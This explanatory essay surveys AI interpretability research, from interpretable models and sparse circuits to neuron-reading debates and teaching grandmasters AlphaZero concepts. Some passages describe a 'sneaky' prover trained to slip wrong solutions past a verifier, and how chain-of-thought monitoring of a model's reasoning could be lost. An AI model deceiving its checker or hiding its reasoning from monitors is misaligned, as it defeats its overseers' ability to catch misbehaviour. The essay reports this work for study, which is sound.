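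Rearrest is very noisy, so under this theory we would expect the three rules to succeed. The theory gives less reason to hope for simple models where the input nearly determines the answer, as a clear photograph of a husky does. It also concerns only mathematical simplicity. A polynomial of lower degree is simpler in this sense, but a judge may still be unable to read it. Rudin and her collaborators wrote much of this work, so it is not independent confirmation.

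### Images and language

One objection to Rudin is that her best evidence comes from data in tables, while the systems people find hardest to understand work with images and language. She partly accepted this, writing that a short list of rules about single pixels would make no sense and that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability.

Her answer for images was a network that compares parts of a picture with examples from its training. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, it matches the head to the head of one known sparrow and the throat to that of another, then adds up the similarities. These comparisons determine the classification, and the networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. However, an ordinary deep network still turns the picture into features, so a birdwatcher can see which parts the network matched but may not know why it scored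 them as similar.

There is even less evidence for Rudin's view when it comes to language. In a table of data, a column headed "age" has a meaning before training begins, whereas a language model has to form its own features from raw text. Nobody has built a fully readable language model that performs as well as the leading ones, but that doesn't show it can't be done, so this is a limit of present methods. Researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, have tried to make language models more readable by changing what the models write and how they are built.

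### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a language model only for getting the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

They then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, which had taken roughly a thousandth of the computing power to train. The verifier learned to judge whether a solution was correct. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data so that old tricks stopped working.

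In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution sets out the right steps but gives 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age, then calculates correctly from that wrong age to reach 75. A hurried reader could easily miss the later mistake.

To find out whether the training also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 evaluators to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before this training, and more of them were correct.

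OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) found that training a model to write legible solutions achieved only half the performance improvement that came from rewarding correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". But people made nearly twice as many errors when they judged solutions from the model trained only for correctness.

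The experiment used one set of easy problems with known answers, so it provides little evidence about harder subjects where nobody has an answer key. Evaluators had to judge whether a solution was right, but not explain it or solve a similar problem, so the experiment measured verification rather than understanding. A clear solution also may not show how the model found its answer, a question Kirchner and colleagues say they ignored.

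The method failed both when the verifier was as large as the prover and when it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that checking may be "fundamentally impossible" for a verifier that is too limited, though they acknowledge poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failure. Even if they are right about that small model, this would not show that people are too limited to check what large models write.

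The tax may also be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training a second to rewrite the solution for readers. A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, does this by training the solver for correctness first, then training a "translator" to turn its solution into a form that weaker systems can check. This suits a reader who only needs to know whether the answer is right. But the translator could write a sound argument that has little to do with how the solver found the answer.

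### Language models with most connections removed

OpenAI's other attempt changed the network itself. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an ordinary network as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". One suspected reason such networks are hard to read is superposition, in which a network uses the same neurons to represent many concepts.

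In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

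They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining part was the circuit for that task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well.

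The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a neuron or a channel that carries signals between neurons. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket, or two because it is nested inside another list. It averages a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to leave out a bracket. Very long lists did cause this error, both in their model and in dense models of similar ability. They could use their explanation to predict mistakes in new cases, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit.

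They studied three circuits this closely, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Even the bracket circuit had hundreds of connections to the rest of the network, and they think it would have been hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

Sparse models have a much larger drawback than prover-verifier training because they need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of comparable ability. With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to understand but worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is better in both respects, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that their method cannot feasibly produce a readable model as capable as the leading ones.

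The "fundamental constraints" the researchers blame limit how efficiently computers can run sparse networks, not what people can grasp. They also mention a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If true, this might be a fixed limit, but they give no evidence for it.

Sparse models might still help people understand dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to carry that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

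*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models. This is encouraging, but the models are still small, and someone who can explain each weight separately may not be able to say why thousands of them together produce a particular answer.

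### Reasoning written in words

Leading language models already write out their reasoning before answering, in ordinary language that people can read without special tools. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and companies can check it for signs of planned misbehavior. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this opportunity "fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They include researchers from three competing companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

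*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains how companies could lose the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. They might change what they reward during training, as Kirchner and colleagues did when they rewarded only correct answers, or adopt a design in which the model does more of its reasoning without putting it into words. The paper proposes tracking both legibility, which is whether people can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A clear text is little use for monitoring if it leaves out important steps. Hard tasks offer some protection, because earlier research found that models need to write down their reasoning to succeed at them.

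OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that September, is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found this largely in adversarial tests, and says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company calls keeping chains of thought monitorable a core research goal, but adds that developers also need ways to examine models that don't depend on reading those chains.

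The overview does not blame the decline on Astra's design, but Fortune (2026) reported that month that the design worried outside experts. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

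Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. He warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Keeping a model's reasoning readable may mean giving up some performance, as OpenAI did with its mathematics solver, and a company that does so could lose customers to rivals that don't. If readable reasoning disappears because of that competition, the limit will be a social one that companies or governments could have prevented by agreeing on a standard.

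## Reading the neurons of a trained network

Companies have released many networks that nobody designed to be readable, and anyone who wants to understand one has to work out what its parts do. Researchers usually start with the neuron, a unit that combines numbers from earlier in the network and passes on a single number, its activation. They say a neuron fires when its activation is large. To find out what a neuron does, they collect the pictures or passages that make it fire most strongly and look for something these have in common.

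In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Some neurons were easy to describe, such as those that fired for curves. But one fired both for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. Someone watching only this neuron fire can't tell whether the network has found a cat or a car.

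### Three features in two neurons

For several years the leading explanation was *superposition*. A feature is something a network represents, such as whether a picture contains a cat. A network with too few neurons to give each feature its own can represent each one with a different combination of activations.

Suppose a network has only two neurons, A and B, to represent cats, cars and teapots. It represents a cat by setting A to 1 and B to 0, a car by setting them to −0.5 and 0.87, and a teapot by setting them to −0.5 and −0.87. On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. If a picture contains several of these objects, the network adds their numbers together.

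To check for a car, a later part of the network multiplies A by −0.5 and B by 0.87, then adds the results to get a score. It checks for cats and teapots the same way, using their own numbers, and ignores any score below zero.

| In the picture | A | B | Cat score | Car score | Teapot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Teapot | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
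| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one object at a time. With a cat and a car together, both scores fall to 0.5, and with all three objects, the numbers cancel and the network detects none of them. These errors matter little if the three rarely appear together. Two neurons could hold more features, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a version with five. But adding features puts the arrows closer together, which makes the network more likely to confuse them.

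Neuron A responds to all three objects, so it is polysemantic. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If the network tracked only cats, at (0.7, 0.7), and cars, at (0.7, −0.7), neuron A would still fire for both. There would be no superposition, because the two arrows are at right angles and neither score affects the other. The cat-and-car neuron therefore doesn't prove superposition on its own.

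Superposition made the obstacle to reading neurons look built into the network. A network that has to represent more things than it has neurons must make some of them share neurons, however good the researchers' tools are. Many ways of sharing would work almost equally well, so researchers would learn nothing about cats or cars from finding that the two share a neuron.

Researchers responded by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one to extract many readable features from a small language model. Olah, a co-author, later said that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, went further in October 2024, saying that for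 fundamental reasons he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, according to Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad*.

Superposition doesn't imply the fixed limit that Bengio's remark asserts. Anyone who knows the three arrows in the example can read off the cat, the car and the teapot. Researchers studying a real network have to discover the arrows, and there may be millions. The difficulty of finding them is a limit of present methods unless someone shows that no method could.

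### Cammarata's second look

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the people who found the cat-and-car neuron, said that he had misunderstood it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that a network's own neurons are readable building blocks that researchers can study directly. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

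He thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also make it fire, while round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Cammarata had studied the network for thousands of hours, but he said he saw the pattern in about five seconds once he looked for it.

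People can find something in common between almost any two things once they look, so the V shape would mean little if it fitted only cats and cars. The bullet train and the pool table are better evidence because they have nothing else obvious in common with cats or cars. However, according to Head Topics, Cammarata made clear in a revision on 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the underlying feature. Someone who sees it fire learns something about the shape in the picture, but still doesn't know which animal or object is there.

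Cammarata got stronger evidence by retraining the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training data, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds. This is evidence against the idea that lack of space forces networks to pack unrelated things together, because the small versions should then have mixed unrelated things the most.

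He also withdrew the other main example from 2020, a circuit in which the network seemed to store its car feature among neurons for dogs. He now says no later part of the network uses that combination, so the network was not storing anything there. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of that kind.

He attributes most of the remaining cases to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron takes on functions related to its first one as training continues. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" an arbitrary pair, because the link between them is in the neuron's history. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes another neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded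 web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them too.

Cammarata calls polysemanticity "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". He lists poor tools, poor explanations and poor learning by the network among its possible causes. The first two are limits of present methods, and people can correct the third by designing the network differently. He may be right about these neurons, but that would not show that superposition never happens. His most complete results also come from an image network that is tiny by current standards.

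### How many neurons are readable

In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used one language model to explain the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL. The project interpreted about 5,200 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times. The two percentages come from different networks and measure different things.

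A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the two figures measure different things. The 1.7 per cent is the share that Cammarata's earlier team found interpretable by its most generous measure, while the 70 per cent is the share that he judges, using newer AI tools, to have one main meaning. The network has not changed, so the increase must come from better tools or a looser standard, and we cannot tell from the two numbers how much comes from each.

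His best-known figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The audit classified "neuron poles", the positive and negative ends of each neuron's activity, so a neuron that does one job when its activation is high and an unrelated one when it is strongly negative can count as two readable poles. About 90 per cent of the poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. thezvi warns against treating the difference between 1.7 and 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement.

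The 90 per cent figure also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. Qwen's Titanic neuron fires most strongly for the ship, but it also fires more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so counting weak activations makes it look less specific. Cammarata says that the percentage changes with such choices and advises against relying on its exact value.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up of 10 November, examined weak activations in another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text to only a few specialised parts of the network. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those parts raised the model's prediction error on text by only 2.9 per cent. So the strong activations, which are easier to explain, seem to account for most of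 the model's ability to predict text.

They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only this description, another model was 95 per cent accurate at telling random text from passages that made the neuron fire. This test is fairly easy, because a description as broad as "American states" might separate passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron ignored every other state.

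In a harder test, the model had to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each word. Tigges and colleagues switched the neuron off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then put the predicted activations in its place. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone, though the test covered only strong activations. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

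Two studies from outside Goodfire partly support the case for neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

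The second study, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), examines transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate a layer using more readable features. It reports that many of these features are "neurons in disguise", since researchers can use a single neuron's activation to predict very accurately when such a feature will fire. In some of their work on untangling networks, researchers may therefore have rediscovered neurons that were already there.

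*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study, reached a more sceptical result. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days without sleep to read the neurons the largest model needs for a single token.

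Neither that study nor Cammarata's essay has been peer reviewed, and inneratom-ai has not yet published a planned test of the 90 per cent claim itself.

### Explaining parts and explaining the whole

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

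His main objection would hold even if every label were right. People may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that their understanding is complete. In an example reported in the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Someone reading the two labels would have no warning of this. The example is fanciful, but an engineer who knows what every neuron usually means may still not know what unusual combinations do.

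Researchers can learn little about such combinations from the average error on ordinary text. A 2.9 per cent rise could be spread evenly or could hide a large failure on a few rare inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out in reply to Goodfire that one original aim of this research was to foresee harmful behaviour in unexpected situations.

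In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each part helps explain the others, as answers do in a jigsaw or crossword. Nobody has yet understood a whole large language model, so this is still a prediction.

Some researchers now study groups of neurons instead of single ones. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed the model's predictions a great deal, with a median change of 4.99 on a scale where 0 means no change. When the researchers instead kept these six, along with four neurons that are always active, and removed all the others in those layers, the median change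 was only 0.053. This is good evidence that these neurons carry out the task, although it is a small one.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the few nearly complete explanations of a trained network. The network was small, with one layer, and had learned to add as if on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

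The network represents each number as a position on a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine. Going up by one means turning through a fixed angle. The network adds two numbers by adding their angles, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It never has to subtract 113, because 150 steps and 37 steps end at the same point.

For each possible answer, the network then calculates the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. If each step were 1/113 of a full turn, an answer wrong by one would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. The network therefore uses five versions of the circle, each with a different and much larger angle per step. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5, and an answer wrong by one totals about −2.

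The researchers tested this explanation by removing frequencies from the calculation. The network could no longer add without the five frequencies, but it did no worse without the others. Someone who knows the method can explain why the network gives 37 and predict its answers for numbers she has not tried, so she understands it in the full sense.

She can do this partly because mathematicians worked out trigonometry long before anyone trained the network. If the network had used mathematics that nobody had yet invented, the same researchers could have measured every weight and still not recognised the method. Present methods would then have limited their understanding of even a tiny network.

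Explanations of large models cover much less. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku with more readable features and drew diagrams of how these affected one another as the model answered a question. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. They then swapped in features for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

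The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagram left out much of the calculation, including how the model selects which earlier words to use. A person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. AI agents may reduce that time, but proofs that finding circuits is computationally hard suggest that agents cannot always find them quickly.

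### Whether to keep trying

How much researchers should invest in this work depends partly on whether the limit is fixed or social. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued for investing more. He wanted something like a medical scan for AI, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He acknowledged that much work remained. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

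Amodei treats opacity as a limit of present methods that research can remove. He also describes a social limit, which is that companies are improving models faster than anyone is learning to understand them. He fears that very powerful AI will arrive before people understand it, so he asks companies to put more people on interpretability and suggests that export controls on advanced chips could give researchers more time.

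Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large model is a complex system whose behaviour may not reduce to mechanisms simple enough for people to understand. A model can take up a terabyte, and any description short enough for a person to grasp would leave out much that affects its behaviour. They also point to years of disappointing results. Google DeepMind, for instance, had just reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

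Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size comes close to asserting a fixed limit, because better tools would not enlarge what one person can hold in mind. But the argument applies only to understanding the complete mechanism. They want researchers to study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, as physicists study the temperature of water rather than each molecule.

The record of disappointing results is weaker support for their view, since it shows only that the methods tried so far fell short. Cammarata's work offers another explanation for some of those results. If neurons were readable all along, researchers may have struggled with sparse autoencoders because they were trying to untangle something less tangled than they thought. The argument about size is harder to dismiss, because a complete explanation involving 286,000 readable neurons for each token would still be more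 than anyone could follow.

But Amodei's goal doesn't require anyone to follow all of that. An inspector can look for signs of a particular danger, and there is early evidence that neurons help with this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results support modest confidence that people can find some problems in a model they don't fully understand. They don't rule out other problems, which Nanda says will be hard to do.

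## Teaching grandmasters chess ideas found by AlphaZero

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, showed in 2018 that popular methods for interpreting neural networks did not explain how the networks worked. After a personal crisis over this, she stopped trying to describe whole networks and instead tried to teach people some of what a network had learned, according to Vzglyad's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ*, a Russian news report on her work.

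Teaching gives researchers a different kind of evidence from reading neurons, because an accurate description of a million neurons might not help anyone do anything. If people get better at a task because of lessons drawn from a network, then humans can learn at least part of what the network learned.

Kim and her colleagues chose chess, where machines are far ahead of people. They used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Players have become stronger by training with chess programs, but according to Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem*, the best programs often play "too far past the human frontier" for anyone to understand fully. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

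### Finding a concept without a name

AlphaZero's network takes in a chess position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The program uses these estimates to search ahead through possible sequences of moves, called lines. It then selects one line over the others it searched.

For each position in a line of moves, the network produces a long list of activations. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a direction among these activations, like the arrows for cats, cars and teapots. They scored positions in the same way, multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding the results.

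The researchers found the weights by comparing lines of play. If a concept explains why AlphaZero prefers one line, that line should score higher on it than the rejected line at each step. For example, in a made-up network with only two activations, A and B, a concept might have weights of 1 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Position | A | B | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after one move | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
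| Rejected line, after one move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Preferred line, after two moves | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Rejected line, after two moves | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.30 |

Neither activation separates the lines on its own, because A and B are both higher in the preferred line after one move but lower after two. The weighted combination is higher in the preferred line both times. In the real network, which has far more activations, many sets of weights could separate the lines, so the method favours a set that uses few activations.

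This method can find a concept without anyone knowing what it means, so it can find ideas for which chess players have no word. A search for "control of the centre" can only show whether AlphaZero represents an idea that people already have. But the method produces a list of numbers, which a grandmaster can't learn from, so Schut and colleagues collected positions that scored highly on each concept and used them as puzzles, with AlphaZero's play as the solution.

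The method also assumes that AlphaZero represents its ideas as directions. The search would miss any idea represented in a more complicated way, so the experiment couldn't test whether people can learn it.

### Choosing what to teach

Many concepts found this way would be useless for the experiment, because grandmasters might already know them or be unable to learn them. Schut and colleagues used one filter for novelty and another for teachability.

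To measure how novel a concept was, the researchers ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. For each set of games, they found the main directions in which the activations varied, then tried to rebuild the concept from those directions. They treated the concept as novel if they could rebuild it more accurately with the directions from AlphaZero's games than with those from human games.

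As a rough analogy, suppose activations in human games varied only from east to west on a map, while those in AlphaZero's games also varied from north to south. Nobody could then build a north-east direction from the human games alone. This comparison measures what people have played, which isn't quite what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

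To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that seldom picked the stronger program's moves in the puzzle positions. They trained it to imitate the stronger program on some of a concept's puzzles, then tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the student improved more than a student trained on unrelated positions, since it had then probably learned something general about the concept.

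The student is a convenient stand-in for a person, but not a very close one. It has the same design as its teacher and can study examples without tiring. A grandmaster might fail to understand a concept that the student learns easily, or might learn one that the student could not, perhaps by connecting it with something else she knows about chess.

Kim took the idea behind this selection from teaching theory. A learner's "zone of proximal development" is what they can't yet do alone but can do with a teacher's help. The researchers wanted concepts in that zone, or "novel yet teachable concepts" in the paper's words (quoted in New Savanna's *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero*, 2025).

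### Four grandmasters

Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in three phases:

1. They solved puzzles for several concepts without help, which gave the researchers a baseline.
2. They studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again without help.

The grandmasters had to work out what the examples had in common, with no explanation of the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

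All four grandmasters did better in the last phase than in the first. This is some evidence that people can learn something from a machine that has surpassed them. The players had studied chess all their lives, and they still seem to have gained something from a short session with examples. For the concepts they learned, the limit had been a lack of suitable lessons.

But the evidence is weak, because there were only four players and Schut and colleagues describe no control group. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in 16. They might also have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or because the later ones were easier. To rule this out, researchers could have given other grandmasters the same two tests without showing them AlphaZero's solutions in between.

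Alternatively, the players may have learned something general rather than the individual concepts. Studying a set of surprising computer moves may make a player more willing to choose surprising moves, which could raise her score on the final puzzles even if she noticed nothing specific to each concept. Researchers could check this by teaching a player one concept and testing her on another. If she improved as much as she did on the concept she was taught, she probably learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style.

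In the later journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept. That seems right, because they only had to show that this kind of teaching is possible and did not estimate how well it works.

We also can't use these results to estimate how much of AlphaZero's chess people could learn, because the experiment included only concepts that a weaker network could learn. Suppose AlphaZero has a thousand concepts that people lack, and a weaker network can learn ten of them. Even if grandmasters learned all ten, we still wouldn't know whether they could learn any of the other 990.

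The 990 failures would not show a fixed limit either, because the weaker network might have needed more examples, better ones, or some simpler concept first. A child who can't learn calculus before algebra may still learn it later. A successful lesson shows that an idea is within reach, but after a failed one, a different lesson or another student might still succeed.

### Finding the move and knowing why

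The final puzzles tested whether players could use an idea in positions they had not seen, which is one part of understanding. Explaining the idea requires more. A strong player often finds the right move because the alternatives look wrong to her, and she may struggle to say why.

The players' comments suggested that they had some explicit grasp of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it is hard to judge how complete it was, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). Such comments are hard to interpret because a good player can think of a sensible reason for almost any strong move after seeing it, and that reason may have little to do with why AlphaZero preferred the move.

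In a more demanding test, a grandmaster would explain a concept to a colleague who had never seen the puzzles. If the explanation improved the colleague's performance on them, it must have conveyed some of the idea. That result would also show that players could teach the concept to each other without AlphaZero, as they do with ideas that people discovered.

### What happened to professional Go

The board game Go provides evidence from many more people. In 2016, the DeepMind program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Professionals have since been able to study programs that play better than they do, without anyone first choosing ideas that seemed easy to teach.

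In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They judged each move with a Go program stronger than any human, comparing the player's chance of winning after her move with her chance after the program's choice. For example, if she had a 52 per cent chance after her move but would have had 55 per cent after the program's, her move was three percentage points worse. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 per move.

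Professionals made significantly better decisions after programs overtook them. They also played more novel moves, meaning moves not seen in earlier games. Shin and colleagues found that novelty became associated with better decisions only after the programs arrived. They suggest that AI may have led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

This study makes up for some weaknesses of the chess experiment. It covers a whole profession over 71 years, so a short run of luck cannot explain the result. But it also lacks a proper control group, because there is no comparable group of Go professionals who never heard of AlphaGo. The timing makes AI the most likely cause, though other changes in how professionals train could have contributed.

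It is harder to tell how much the players understood. Because a program judged the moves, anyone who memorised openings that a program rates highly would score well without knowing why they worked. Lee, who retired three years after his defeat, makes a similar complaint in Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think* (2026). He says he learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is not art.

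Memorising can't fully explain what players gain from AI, since a Go game soon reaches positions that nobody has prepared for. One leading professional in the article describes what she gets from studying with AI as more a gut feeling than a chain of reasoning. Such a feeling is knowledge if it helps her choose well in new positions. But she also says that AI seems to think "in a higher dimension", and the article reports that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind its moves.

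That looks like a limit of current methods. A Go program shows a player its top move and an estimate of her chance of winning, but she has to guess the principle herself. Go players have had good answers for years, but little of the kind of teaching that Schut and colleagues tried in chess. Nobody yet knows how much Go professionals would learn from puzzles that each illustrated a single idea.

### Teaching scientists

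It is unclear whether this approach would work outside games. According to Vzglyad, Kim herself says that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. She also doubts that scientists would be satisfied with being able to solve problems if they couldn't explain the method to their colleagues. Her remarks appear in an excerpt from Huckins's *The Prediction Revolution*, a book about scientists who use AI to make predictions they can't explain.

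Chess puzzles are convenient for teaching because each fits on one board, a program can mark the answer at once, and there are endless new examples. Some scientific questions are similar. A chemist could look at pairs of molecules, guess which dissolves more easily, and check her guesses against measurements. If examples chosen from a network improved her guesses, she would have learned something from it. But she would still have to tell other chemists what she had noticed before they could test it or build on it, whereas a chess player can win games on intuition alone.

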